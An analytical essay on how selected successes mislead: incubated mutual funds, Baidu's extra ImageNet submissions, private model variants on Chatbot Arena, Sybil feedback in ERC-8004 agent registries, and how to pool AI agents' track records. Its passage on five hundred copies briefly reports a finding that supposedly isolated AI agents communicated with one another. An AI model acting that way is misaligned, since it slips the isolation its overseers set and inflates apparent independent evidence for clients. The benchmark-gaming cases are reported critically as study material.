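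Evans (2010) found in *Mutual Fund Incubation* that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% a year after adjustment for risk. Once open to the public, they attracted more money than other funds, and then their lead disappeared. The study covered 1996 to 2005, when fund families incubated almost a quarter of their new funds. The Darden School describes a firm that started a dozen or so funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, but its performance as a public fund was mediocre.

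Moderate selection is enough to produce a lead of 3.5%. If luck alone gives a fund's annual return a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the standard deviation of its average return over three years is 6/√3, or about 3.5 points. A fund family that opens only the best four of every ten funds to the public will then get an average lead of about 3.3 points a year without any skill.

Fund families seem to have picked the funds whose raw returns would sell best. Evans's 2009 paper found that the funds they opened to the public had earned over 13 percentage points a year more than the funds they closed, but the gap was not statistically significant after adjusting for risk. The same families promoted and demoted managers on risk-adjusted returns, which are the better measure, and raw returns made no difference to those decisions. Investors' money also followed a fund's record much more than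 its manager's, so a manager whose fund failed in incubation could start another with a clean record.

Evans's two papers don't fully explain why incubated funds beat other funds by 3.5% after adjustment for risk. Choosing which funds to open can't be the whole explanation if the opened and closed funds did about equally well on a risk-adjusted basis. The closed funds' returns may have been too noisy for a real difference to show up, or incubated funds may have received help that ended when they opened.

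### A 62% return on $300,000

At least one fund did get such help. In 1996 the Van Kampen Growth Fund returned 61.99%, 20 percentage points more than the next best fund in its category. It was an incubator fund that held between $200,000 and $380,000 for most of that year. The SEC's order, *Van Kampen Investment Advisory Corp. and Alan Sachtleben* (1999), attributes more than half of the return to 31 "hot" initial public offerings, meaning new shares that trade above their offer price as soon as trading in them begins. The fund bought only 100 to 400 shares in each.

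A $30,000 gain adds 10 percentage points to the return of a $300,000 fund, but less than 0.03 points to that of a $110 million fund. The Growth Fund reached $110 million less than six weeks after it opened in February 1997, as the number of shareholders rose from 14 to 14,883. Its advertisement showed its return and top ranking without mentioning the new share issues. The chief investment officer had ordered a study of how much those issues had contributed to the return, but did not tell the fund's trustees about it.

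Van Kampen paid a $100,000 penalty and the officer paid $25,000, both without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC described the case as the first of its kind. The offence was concealing where the return came from, but the SEC did not object to incubation itself. The penalties were small for a fund that had raised $109 million, since even a 1% annual fee on that sum would bring in over $1 million.

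The Van Kampen fund's record came from conditions that could not continue once the fund had customers, so knowing how many other funds Van Kampen had incubated would not have helped an investor. An agent would mislead clients in the same way if it earned its record on small jobs while its operator's staff quietly fixed its mistakes.

A fund's holdings also affect its chance of a spectacular record. In *Investor preference for skewness and the incubation of mutual funds*, Gibson and Finke (2014) studied 1,698 US share funds and classed 389 as incubated. Among the incubated funds, those with more positively skewed returns, meaning occasional gains far larger than usual, attracted more money when they opened. Average returns then fell by about a third, before adjusting for risk, while assets more than quadrupled. An earlier study they cite found a larger reversal, in which incubator funds beat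 the market by 3.58 percentage points before they opened and trailed it by 4.23 afterwards.

A fund family has a reason to make risky bets during incubation, because more variable returns put the best fund further ahead and the family can close the ones that do badly. An operator who wants one star agent would likewise do better with erratic agents than with steady ones.

### Why the opening date matters and size does not

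Researchers who use fund databases need to exclude incubation results. Evans (2010) found that filtering by a fund's age or by the date of its ticker removed the bias from incubation, but dropping small funds did not.

A fund family obtains a ticker, the short code investors use to look up a fund, when it is ready to open the fund to the public. The ticker filter discards all returns from before the fund had a ticker, and the age filter discards the early part of every fund's record. Both remove results that the family had already seen when it decided which funds to open. The family could not select on later returns, just as the operator of a trading agent cannot select on calls it has not yet made.

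A size filter would also remove some of the bias, since incubator funds are usually small, but it would miss the larger ones. Those in Gibson and Finke's sample held $18 million on average before they opened, so a cut-off of $10 million would keep many of their early returns. The filter would also throw out the returns of honest small funds that had been open to the public from the start, even though small size does not cause the bias.

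The age filter also discards the early results of honest funds, and it misses part of any incubation that lasts longer than the cut-off. The ticker date is more exact, but it works only because a body outside the fund family records the dates.

Neither filter deals with a family that experiments in public. The University of Michigan's *Mutual fund investors* describes research on families that run many funds with very different strategies so that one will become a star by chance. The star also brings money into the family's other funds. According to the researchers, the families that do this usually have poor investment abilities.

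A complete database would at least show such a family's failures. A rule that ignored an AI agent's results from before its public launch would have the same gap as the two filters, because an operator could run its trials in public.

### Funds that opened despite poor records

Fund families consider more than returns when they choose which incubated funds to open to the public. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, examined 3,610 US share funds from 1999 to September 2014 and identified 817, or 23%, as incubated. Of these, 354 (43%) had trailed the average fund with the same objective during incubation, compared with an expected none if families opened only winners and roughly half if they ignored performance. Families were more likely to open a laggard when investors were putting a lot of money into funds of its type, which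 suggests that the families wanted something to sell in a popular category.

This doesn't overturn Evans's result. Shirley and Stark also found that incubated funds outperformed on average, by up to 3.41% a year, and winners that are far ahead can raise the average that much. But it does mean an investor should not treat every incubated fund as the best of a hidden batch. The correction for luck that suits a fund with an excellent record would be too large for a fund that opened with a mediocre one.

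Fund families could also select by timing. Shirley and Stark found that families opened funds sooner when the funds were doing well and kept laggards in incubation for longer. They suggest that families were taking advantage of a lucky run before it ended. This works even with a single fund. Someone who guesses the answers to nine yes-or-no questions has a 50% chance of finishing with more right than wrong, but a 75% chance of being ahead at some point. With 99 questions, the chance of being ahead at some point rises to 92%. An operator who can choose when to start showing an agent's record therefore gets many attempts from one agent, so counting agents does not reveal how many attempts there were.

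### What the SEC allowed

US rules only partly covered incubation. According to *Star Creation*, a legal critique of the practice, the SEC barred funds from advertising returns earned before they registered with it. But a fund family could register a fund at the start, keep it out of public view and later advertise its record. The family didn't have to tell investors about the selection or warn them that such returns seldom last. It could also choose favourable results from predecessor funds, similar funds and private accounts. *Star Creation* calls for much greater disclosure or an outright ban.

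Evans disagrees about the remedy. In the Darden School's article, Evans favors teaching investors to use the right measures over regulating the funds, and advises them to avoid funds whose assets have suddenly jumped and to consider index funds. Investors can follow that advice without knowing about a fund family's failures. But they can't judge whether a particular record is lucky without knowing how many funds the family closed, which education won't tell them.

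The exceptions to the rules show how hard it is to regulate intent. SEC staff had agreed not to recommend action against new funds that took over the record of an earlier, unregistered account. Two of the conditions were that the managers ran the fund and the account in equivalent ways, and that they had created the account for purposes "entirely unrelated to the establishment of a performance track record". The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, worried in *Presentation of Related Performance Information* (1997) that fund families would misread the exception as encouragement to start private accounts and convert only the successful ones.

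The Institute asked the industry's self-regulator to ban the records of incubator accounts from sales material. It also proposed that a fund family advertising the results of its private accounts be required to pool all accounts with similar strategies, so that it could not advertise only the best ones. The pooling rule is easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a family left out an account but can hardly prove why the family opened it.

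### Baidu's extra accounts

AI researchers also used to limit attempts by rule. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in 2015 its contest was the leading test of image recognition. The organisers kept the labels of 100,000 test photographs secret. A team could upload its software's answers to a server at most twice a week, and the server returned the error rate.

In May 2015, researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.82%. The following month, the organisers announced that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, including more than 40 within five days in March. The rule would have allowed about 48 over the whole period. The organisers barred the team for 12 months. Baidu apologised and dismissed the team's leader.

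The team can't have gained much from luck. With an error rate near 4.6% on 100,000 photographs, chance moves the result by about 0.07 percentage points. The luckiest of 200 equally good, independent entries would gain about 0.18 points, and the luckiest of the permitted 48 about 0.15. Entries from one team mostly fail on the same photographs, so the real gain from luck was probably smaller.

The team gained more from feedback, because after each submission it could see whether its latest change had helped on these particular photographs, and keep or drop it. After 200 rounds of this, software may do better on the test photographs than on new ones. The formula for the best of *N* independent attempts leaves this out because it assumes that nobody learns from one attempt to the next.

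### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Ten years later, a company could try many versions of a model on the most prominent AI ranking without extra accounts. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows visitors two anonymous models' answers to their request and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates competitors' strength from contests between pairs. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another will win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

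In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected a sample of contests from January to March 2025 and identified the companies behind the anonymous models. Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting those on Arena's separate ranking for image tasks. Google had tested 10, and The Decoder reports that Amazon tested 7. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs. A provider could release its preferred variant, and Arena would publish only that variant's score.

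The paper discloses that several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking. During these months Cohere ran four private variants of its own, which the paper describes as experiments for the study.

How much private testing raises a score is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points from testing twenty in another. These figures can't rest on the same assumptions. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, their standard deviation would have to be about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second.

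Arena's operators, then called LMArena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the spread used in the simulation was arbitrary and had nothing to do with Arena's data. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

Most of the disagreement comes from two sources of gain, one of which is luck in the voting. A score based on *n* votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of roughly 350/√*n* points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. If Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good, the luckiest would have led the average by about 22 points after 1,000 votes and 13 after 3,000. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the lead would be about 14 points, close to LMArena's figure of 11.

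The other source is real differences between variants, and a gain of 50 or 100 points would have to come mostly from those. LMArena regards this as a benefit because the ranking helps companies find their best models. That is fair if "best" means what Arena's voters like, but a client who wants accurate legal research or safe code would learn less from the choice.

Singh and colleagues also ran two tests on the live site. They entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names, and it scored 1,069 under one and 1,052 under the other, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a provider who can publish the higher score and discard the lower one still benefits from the noise. In the second test, two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. That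 gap is about twice its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real.

They also disagree about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues call it an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred providers. LMArena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could enter as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. But equal access only makes the ranking fairer to the companies. If every provider tested 27 variants, every score would be too high, and readers still wouldn't know by how much.

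Hidden attempts also gave developers information, as they had given Baidu. Cohere collected roughly three times as many user prompts when it went from one variant to three. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that an AI system judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show that human voters would respond in the same way. The experiment is good evidence that a model can adapt to the kind of request Arena's visitors make, but weaker evidence of how much this would raise its Arena score.

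Llama 4's high score also came from a different model than the one people could download. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder reports that the standard version scored much lower when it entered the ranking. A reader who corrected the first score for 27 attempts would still have been judging a model they couldn't download.

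### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has since changed its rules but still allows private testing. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on April 30, 2026, states that all providers may test multiple variants of a model before making it public, "subject to our system's constraints". Each variant runs under an anonymous label until it has at least 1,000 votes or the provider withdraws it. Arena then gives the results to the provider and removes the variant. If the provider later releases a model tested this way, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release.

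Arena has also tightened its rules for public models. A provider cannot stop a test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the result regardless. A company that wants a score for an upcoming model must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one it will release, which addresses the substitution in the Llama 4 case. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had effectively dropped out of the contests, although the official list contained only 47.

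Fresh votes deal with luck in the same way as the ticker filter, since the provider chose the model before anyone cast them. They do so only partially if Arena also keeps counting the earlier votes. A lucky lead of 22 points after 1,000 votes would shrink to about 7 after 2,000 more if all the votes counted equally, and would vanish if only the new ones counted. Fresh votes do not remove an advantage a company gained by adapting its model to Arena's visitors, because the new voters are similar people with similar requests.

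Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on private tests, for example three variants at a time. The 2026 policy does neither. A reader can now have more confidence in a model's final score, but still can't find out how many other variants were tested or how they scored.

### What outsiders could see of the failures

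In all these cases somebody had a record of the failures, but the people relying on the successes rarely did.

| Case | Could outsiders count the attempts? | Could they see how the failures did? |
|---|---|---|
| Public funds that closed | Yes, if the database kept dead funds | Yes, from returns published at the time |
| Incubated funds | Not from advertisements; Evans reconstructed many from SEC filings | Only by searching the same filings |
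| Baidu's ImageNet entries | Not until the organisers linked the 30 accounts | No, but the organisers could |
| Private variants on Arena | Only roughly, by sampling contests | No, only Arena and the provider could |

Counting the attempts is less useful without their scores. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants but did not see their final results, so they had to assume how much the variants differed, and LMArena criticized that assumption. Evans had both the number of funds and their returns from the filings, so he could compare the funds that families opened with those they closed.

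The failures also have to be traceable to whoever produced them. The ImageNet server had received all of Baidu's submissions, but they appeared to come from 30 separate entrants until the organisers connected the accounts. Tracing was easier for Evans because the filings named each fund's principal shareholders.

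## Invented feedback in registries of AI agents

Some registries of AI agents run on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Unlike the SEC filings that Evans used, these registries list only wallets, not owners, and anyone can open as many wallets as they like. ERC-8004, the standard for such registries, went live on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026. Every rating in its registries is public, so researchers can measure how much feedback comes from accounts that appear to work together.

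### Who may rate an agent

ERC-8004 defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. The reputation registry stores feedback from clients. The validation registry is meant for independent checks, such as a third party rerunning a job, but it was not yet in use by mid-May 2026, so feedback was the only evidence in the registries of how well an agent worked.

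An identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and feedback is attached to the identity. Someone who buys a well-rated identity therefore gets its past ratings, even if a different agent will do the work from then on.

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it. This stopped strangers from rating the agent, but it let the agent choose who rated it, and an operator could still authorise its own extra accounts. A later draft published by Ethereum kept the rule but stated that "Sybil attacks are still possible, inflating the reputation of fake agents".

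The live version has no such rule. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), anyone with a wallet can rate an agent, except its owner and the owner's approved operators. Raters don't have to put up a deposit, and their wallets can be new. An owner can therefore easily get around the exception by rating the agent from another wallet.

The designers left the people who use the ratings to filter out invented feedback. Software that requests an agent's average score from the registry has to supply a list of the reviewers to count. CryptoSlate reports that the specification requires the list because summaries of all reviewers are vulnerable to Sybil accounts and spam. But a list only helps someone who already knows which reviewers to trust. The designers expected other services to rate the reviewers, and few people who use the ratings could do that themselves. Quicknode's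 site gives less weight to feedback from wallets with little history, but an attacker can open wallets in advance and build up a history for them.

### What the registries held by May 2026

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains, from launch to May 13, 2026. They then looked for reviewers who seemed to share a controller, flagged them as Sybil accounts and removed their feedback.

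| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no feedback left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

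Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7%, had a valid file that declared a service, and a declaration doesn't show that the service works. More than half of the identities on Ethereum had no link to a file at all. Registrations have kept growing, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities in blockchain markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026.

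Most agents on Ethereum have no ratings. In a separate count up to June 9, OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95% had never been reviewed, which agrees with the table. Ratings are much more common on Base, but 41% of the rated agents there had no link to a file, so a client could not have learned from the registry what they did or how to contact them.

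### How far the Sybil flag can err

A reviewer can't file feedback from a new wallet until someone sends that wallet money for the network's fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder and flagged reviewers who had the same one, whether on a single blockchain or several.

This method can flag innocent people. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay out many customers' withdrawals from one wallet, so strangers can have the same first funder. The study excludes wallets that were first funded by a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, but it doesn't describe a similar exclusion for exchanges or give an error rate.

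The method can also miss Sybil accounts, because an operator can fund each wallet from a different source. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, and the basic rule ignores payments from contracts. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 made no later transactions. Xiong and colleagues found this group only by identifying who had triggered the contract's payments.

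Reviewers' behaviour supports some of the flags. Nine wallets on Ethereum with the same funder wrote 90 feedback records about just three agents, and 89% of their scores were 100. A group of 20 wallets on BNB Smart Chain is harder to explain. It wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of all the feedback on that blockchain, and 73% of its scores were 70. Someone inventing praise would probably give higher scores. These wallets could belong to an automated rating service, which would make them coordinated but not necessarily dishonest.

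Flagged reviewers' effect on scores varied by blockchain. Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged feedback from agents that also had feedback from unflagged reviewers. These agents' scores fell by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, rose by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and barely changed on Base. Inflation on Ethereum was worst among the agents a client is most likely to hire, those with a valid file and a declared service. Their scores fell by a median of 16 points.

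Zhang, Luo and Kate call the flagged groups "candidate" campaigns, which is fair because the evidence shows common funding but not intent. Anyone relying on the registry should still discount these groups' ratings, because ratings from 20 wallets controlled by one company amount to one opinion, even if that opinion is honest.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet before a relying party can trust it, and found that the registries met none of them. All the ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few hostile raters must not be able to move the score as they please. Each rating must come from a real interaction with the agent, and faking the score must cost more than the attacker can gain from it.

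The ratings don't share a scale because the live registry accepts almost any number, along with a tag that the reviewer makes up. Some reviewers rate agents out of 100 and some out of five, while others enter 1 to show that an agent is reachable or report the agent's revenue in dollars. An agent with a quality score of 95 and a 1 for being reachable averages 48. Using only ratings with the same tag doesn't fix this, because even the ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum mix the five-point and 100-point scales. Xiong and colleagues recommend an official list of tags, each with a fixed unit and range, and averages that never combine different tags.

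A plain average is also easy to manipulate. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single extra rating of

(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its score down to zero, and the registry would accept that number.

If the registry capped ratings at 100, an attacker would need more of them. The number of perfect ratings it takes to raise an average from *m* to τ is

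*n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ),

rounded up. An agent with a single rating of 80 needs one rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Few agents have many ratings, so one perfect rating would be enough to bring the median agent on each blockchain up to 90, and five or fewer would be enough for between 68% and 88% of agents.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median, or an average that leaves out extreme values, and limiting how much each reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median would make the rating of −155,000 harmless, but a large number of fake reviewers could still shift it. If an agent has 1,000 honest ratings of 80, then 1,001 fake ratings of 100 raise its median to 100. At the typical fee on Base, those fake ratings would cost about $2.70, plus the expense of setting up the wallets if each wallet may rate only once.

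Filing one feedback record cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. To estimate what an attacker might gain, Xiong and colleagues looked at payments to agents on Base made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services. Among agents whose payments they could identify, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a fake rating there, and the mean was $16.74. Past income is only a rough guide to what a cheat could earn, but such small sums suggest that stealing from clients was not yet a strong motive for faking ratings. The study did not examine whether anyone had lost money because of fake ratings. Xiong and colleagues propose that the cost of a rating should rise with its influence, for instance through a deposit that the reviewer loses if someone successfully disputes the rating.

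### Ratings without evidence of a purchase

Reviewers can attach a proof of payment or a link to a completed task, but between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback on each blockchain has neither. Xiong and colleagues also found that 93.8% of reviewers on Base had not paid any agent with the kind of payment that x402 uses. These reviewers wrote 94.9% of the feedback there. Some of them may have used free services or paid in another way. Still, this result doesn't depend on who funded the reviewers' wallets, so it supports the conclusion that most of the feedback is poor evidence even if the Sybil flag is often wrong.

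The few ratings that cite a payment give reason to doubt the flag itself. On Base, 770 records include a claimed proof of payment, and 92.6% of them come from flagged reviewers, the same share as among records without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a relying party can learn nothing from a claimed proof, because reviewers can enter whatever they like and nobody verifies it. But they report that 669 records cite payments that can be matched to real transactions. By subtraction, at least about 600 of the records from flagged reviewers must cite a real payment.

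One explanation is that operators paid their own agents, which costs little because the money comes back to them. Another is that the flagged payers were real customers whose wallets had all been funded by the same platform. The blockchain data can't show which explanation is correct, because all but one of the 669 payments went into a single shared escrow account, which hides the link between the payer and the agent.

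Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring each rating to cite a payment or task that the registry can verify, or at least showing clients how many ratings have such evidence. They would also limit influence per controller instead of per wallet, and ban ratings from any wallet that shares a funder with the agent's owner. The ban would turn their research method into a rule, so honest customers it wrongly flagged could not rate the agent, and attackers would have a reason to fund each wallet separately. Xiong and colleagues did not build or test any of their proposals.

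### What concentrated ownership shows

On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets with agents hold 58.5% of the agents, and on Base the figure is 54.9%. A wallet with thousands of agents could belong to someone preparing a Sybil or survivorship attack, or to a platform that registers agents for its customers. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot had received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Another platform, Olas, kept 605 identities, each connected to a separate service, in a shared contract.

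The researchers examined the 50 accounts on each blockchain that had received the most identities, and could connect about a fifth of those accounts' agents to known platforms. The remaining agents include those held by accounts with no known owner, one of which received 3,200 identities on BNB Smart Chain. Platforms therefore explain part of the concentration, but the study does not explain the rest.

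Evenly spread ownership does not prove independence either. On BNB Smart Chain, the top 1% of wallets own only 12.1% of the agents. Yet 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on that blockchain, have essentially the same description, as AI trading agents that work across several blockchains. This pattern could come from a service that gave each customer one agent or from a single operator with tens of thousands of wallets. Concentration is measured by wallet, and the number of people who control those wallets could be much smaller.

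### Popularity without fake accounts

Attackers can also fake popularity without Sybil accounts. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes an attack on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The attackers uploaded 428 harmless versions of a package within two hours. Three days later, when the package had more than 30,000 downloads, they added a malicious version. In all they uploaded 724 versions, which brought in about 50,000 downloads. Tenable's FAQ on a malicious package called ambar-src, apparently the same one, dates the first upload to February 13, 2026.

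Both download counts average about 70 per version, as one would expect if the same machines fetched every new upload. In an article by the security company ReversingLabs, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs attributes the downloads to mirrors, which keep copies of the library, and to security scanners. The attackers only had to keep publishing new versions to raise the counts. Krell adds that AI coding tools recommend packages based on popularity, so inflated counts could lead them to recommend malicious code, making it more popular still.

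A search for accounts with a common controller would not have exposed this trick, because the machines that downloaded the package were not connected to the attackers. An agent registry would have the same weakness if it ranked agents by how many outside systems had contacted them, since automated crawlers may contact every new agent it lists.

### Why selection is harder to detect

Xiong and colleagues measured fabrication, so their data don't show how common survivorship attacks are. Simulations can't show this either. For example, *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests a reputation system by simulating colluding agents that disguise themselves across different topics. Such a simulation can show whether a defence works against an attack the researchers chose, but not how common that attack is in real markets.

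Fabricated feedback leaves evidence in the record. Fake reviewers may share a funder, repeat the same scores, or rate an agent that nobody could have used. A researcher can delete their ratings and see what remains. This method doesn't work against a survivorship attack, because the winner's record is true and there are no fake ratings to delete.

An outsider can learn little from a winning record among the 49,187 trading agents with the same description. If each agent had guessed 15 times whether a price would rise or fall, an average of 1.5 agents would have got every guess right. Advertising a winner would be a survivorship attack if one operator ran all the agents, but if a separate customer ran each one, the winner's owner might honestly believe the agent was skilled. The record would look the same in both cases, and a client should give it equally little weight.

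To measure selection among agents, a researcher would have to find the failed agents and trace them to their operators, as Evans did for mutual funds. Trading agents are probably the easiest place to start, because those that trade on a blockchain leave a public record of profits and losses. For most other agents, the registries contain only opinions about their work, most of them from flagged reviewers.

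The researcher could group the agents by common funding, with the same risk of errors as before. Even a correct grouping would not prove an attack, since honest developers also abandon agents that do badly. The researcher would also need to know what the operator told clients about the failures, which is in advertisements and sales pages, not on the blockchain.

An operator could register many blank identities, wait, and later attach a successful agent to one of them to make it look long-established. This form of selection might leave a trace, but Xiong and colleagues found little sign of it up to May 2026. Few owners filled in an identity after registering it blank, and on Ethereum 92% of those who did took less than a day. But an operator can also test a thousand agents privately and register only the best one, and the failures then never appear on the blockchain.

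## What counts as one agent

A track record could belong to the model, the configured system (a model with its instructions and tools), the account (the name, wallet or key that the results appear under) or the operator. Many unconnected businesses use the same model, such as Claude Fable 5.2. In the ERC-8004 registries, feedback stays with a token that its owner can sell, so a good rating may outlast both the software and the people who earned it.

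The table applies each answer to five hard cases.

| Case | If the record is the model's | The configured system's | The account's | The operator's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model goes behind an old account | New record | New record | Old record continues | Old record continues |
| One operator runs 500 copies | One record, shared with every other user of the model | One record | 500 records | One record |
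| The owner sells the identity | Continues if the buyer keeps the model | Continues if the buyer keeps the system | Continues | The buyer's record applies |
| One firm runs agents for many clients | One record per model | One record per configuration | At least one record per client | One record |
| An operator hides behind shell companies | No effect | No effect, if outsiders can recognise the system | Separate records | Separate records, unless someone traces the owner |

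### A new model behind an old account

An operator can suddenly change an agent's abilities by replacing its model. Suppose an account shows 1,000 jobs with 10 failures, and the operator then switches to a cheaper model that fails one job in ten. After 100 more jobs, the account shows 20 failures in 1,100, or 1.8%, although each new job now has a 10% chance of failing.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving a system a new identifier whenever its underlying model changes. A version with extra training would also get a new identifier, linked to the original's. Without that link, an operator could escape a bad record by making a trivial change.

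Small changes are harder to deal with. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares an agent to the ship of Theseus, whose planks the crew replaces one by one. An agent may get an updated model, then new instructions, then new memories, with no obvious point at which it becomes a different agent.

Investment firms have the same difficulty when they merge or reorganise. Many follow the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), a voluntary code for reporting results. CFA Institute's *GIPS® Standards Handbook for Firms* (2020) tells a firm to end its record if a change has in effect made it a new firm, to continue the record but disclose the change if it is material, and otherwise to carry on as before. The firm itself decides which applies, and it has an incentive to keep a good record and end a bad one. An agent registry could avoid this problem by keeping all the results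 in one history and marking the date of each change, so clients can compare results before and after it.

### Five hundred copies

Chan and colleagues propose a separate ID for each instance, which is roughly one user's session with an AI system. This makes sense for investigating incidents, because an attacker may hijack one instance and leave the others alone. It works badly for judging skill. If 500 instances of a system do 20 jobs each and the system fails 2% of the time, about 334 of them will have no failures. Clients who check records by ID will see 334 flawless agents, but these are all the same system, which has failed about 200 of its 10,000 jobs.

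Successes from separate accounts may not be independent evidence. Chan and colleagues treat instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as a bank account. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. When agents can exchange solutions, a single discovery may explain hundreds of successes, and a client who counts each success as independent will be far too confident.

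### An identity with a new owner

CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019) sets the conditions under which a firm that takes over an investment team can present the team's earlier results as part of its own record. Substantially all the decision-makers must join the new firm, their decision-making process must stay largely intact and independent, the firm must hold documents that support the results, and the record must have no gap.

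Applying these conditions takes judgement. CFA Institute's *Q & A Database* describes a manager who changed firms after making every investment decision for a group of accounts, with help from a research department and a trading desk that stayed behind. The new employer has to decide whether the manager alone counts as "substantially all" of the decision-makers.

For an AI agent, the configured system is the counterpart of the team. Someone who buys a well-rated wallet and puts different software behind it has no claim to the ratings. A buyer of the whole system can fairly cite its past work as evidence of skill, but not of the new owner's honesty. A buyer who searches a thousand operators' agents for the best record may also acquire a lucky survivor without ever having run an agent that failed.

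### Many clients, and many companies

Agents' results should be counted together when one party could leave out the failures and show the successes. If a supplier builds similar tax agents for 300 accountancy firms and gives each firm its own account, a new client learns most from all 300 records together. A platform that only registers agents designed by its customers is different, because it doesn't choose which of them to advertise.

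Shell companies make it hard to find the party behind an agent. Arbel and colleagues note that many US states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it. The GIPS handbook treats two legal entities as one firm if they present themselves to clients as one business. This test works for an honest group of companies, but a fraudster will present each company as independent. A rule for agents would have to depend on who owns and controls the companies instead.

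### The argument for pooling

These cases suggest that skill belongs mainly to the configured system, while the choice of which results to show belongs to the operator. The argument for judging an agent by its operator's pooled record runs as follows:

1. An operator sees its agents' results before deciding which agents to show.
2. The results of the agents it drops are evidence about the agents it shows.
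3. Clients who see only one account don't get that evidence.
4. An operator can replace an account more easily than its own legal identity.
5. Clients should therefore start from the pooled results of all the operator's comparable agents, and then adjust for the agent's own record.

Nobody is likely to dispute that operators see the results first. The conclusion covers only comparable agents because the dropped agents' results matter much more if they are copies of the agent the operator presents than if their designs are unrelated. Clients lack the evidence wherever failures disappear or are listed under unconnected names, as they are in today's registries. The weakest premise is that legal identities are hard to replace. It fails if an operator can cheaply set up companies or borrow other people's names.

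Pooling also changes what an operator gains by cheating. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, who are both content as long as either does well. If the law punishes only the twin who did wrong, she can hand her assets to her sister beforehand, or her sister can confess in her place. To deter them, the law has to punish both. An operator with many accounts is in the same position, because it doesn't care which account does well. A bad rating on one account does it little harm unless the rating also counts against the others.

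### The composite rule

GIPS already requires this kind of pooling. A composite is a group of accounts that a firm manages with a similar mandate, objective or strategy. Its return is the average of the accounts' returns, weighted by the money in each. A firm must put every actual, fee-paying account it has discretion to manage into at least one composite. CFA Institute says the purpose is to prevent firms from "cherry-picking their best performance".

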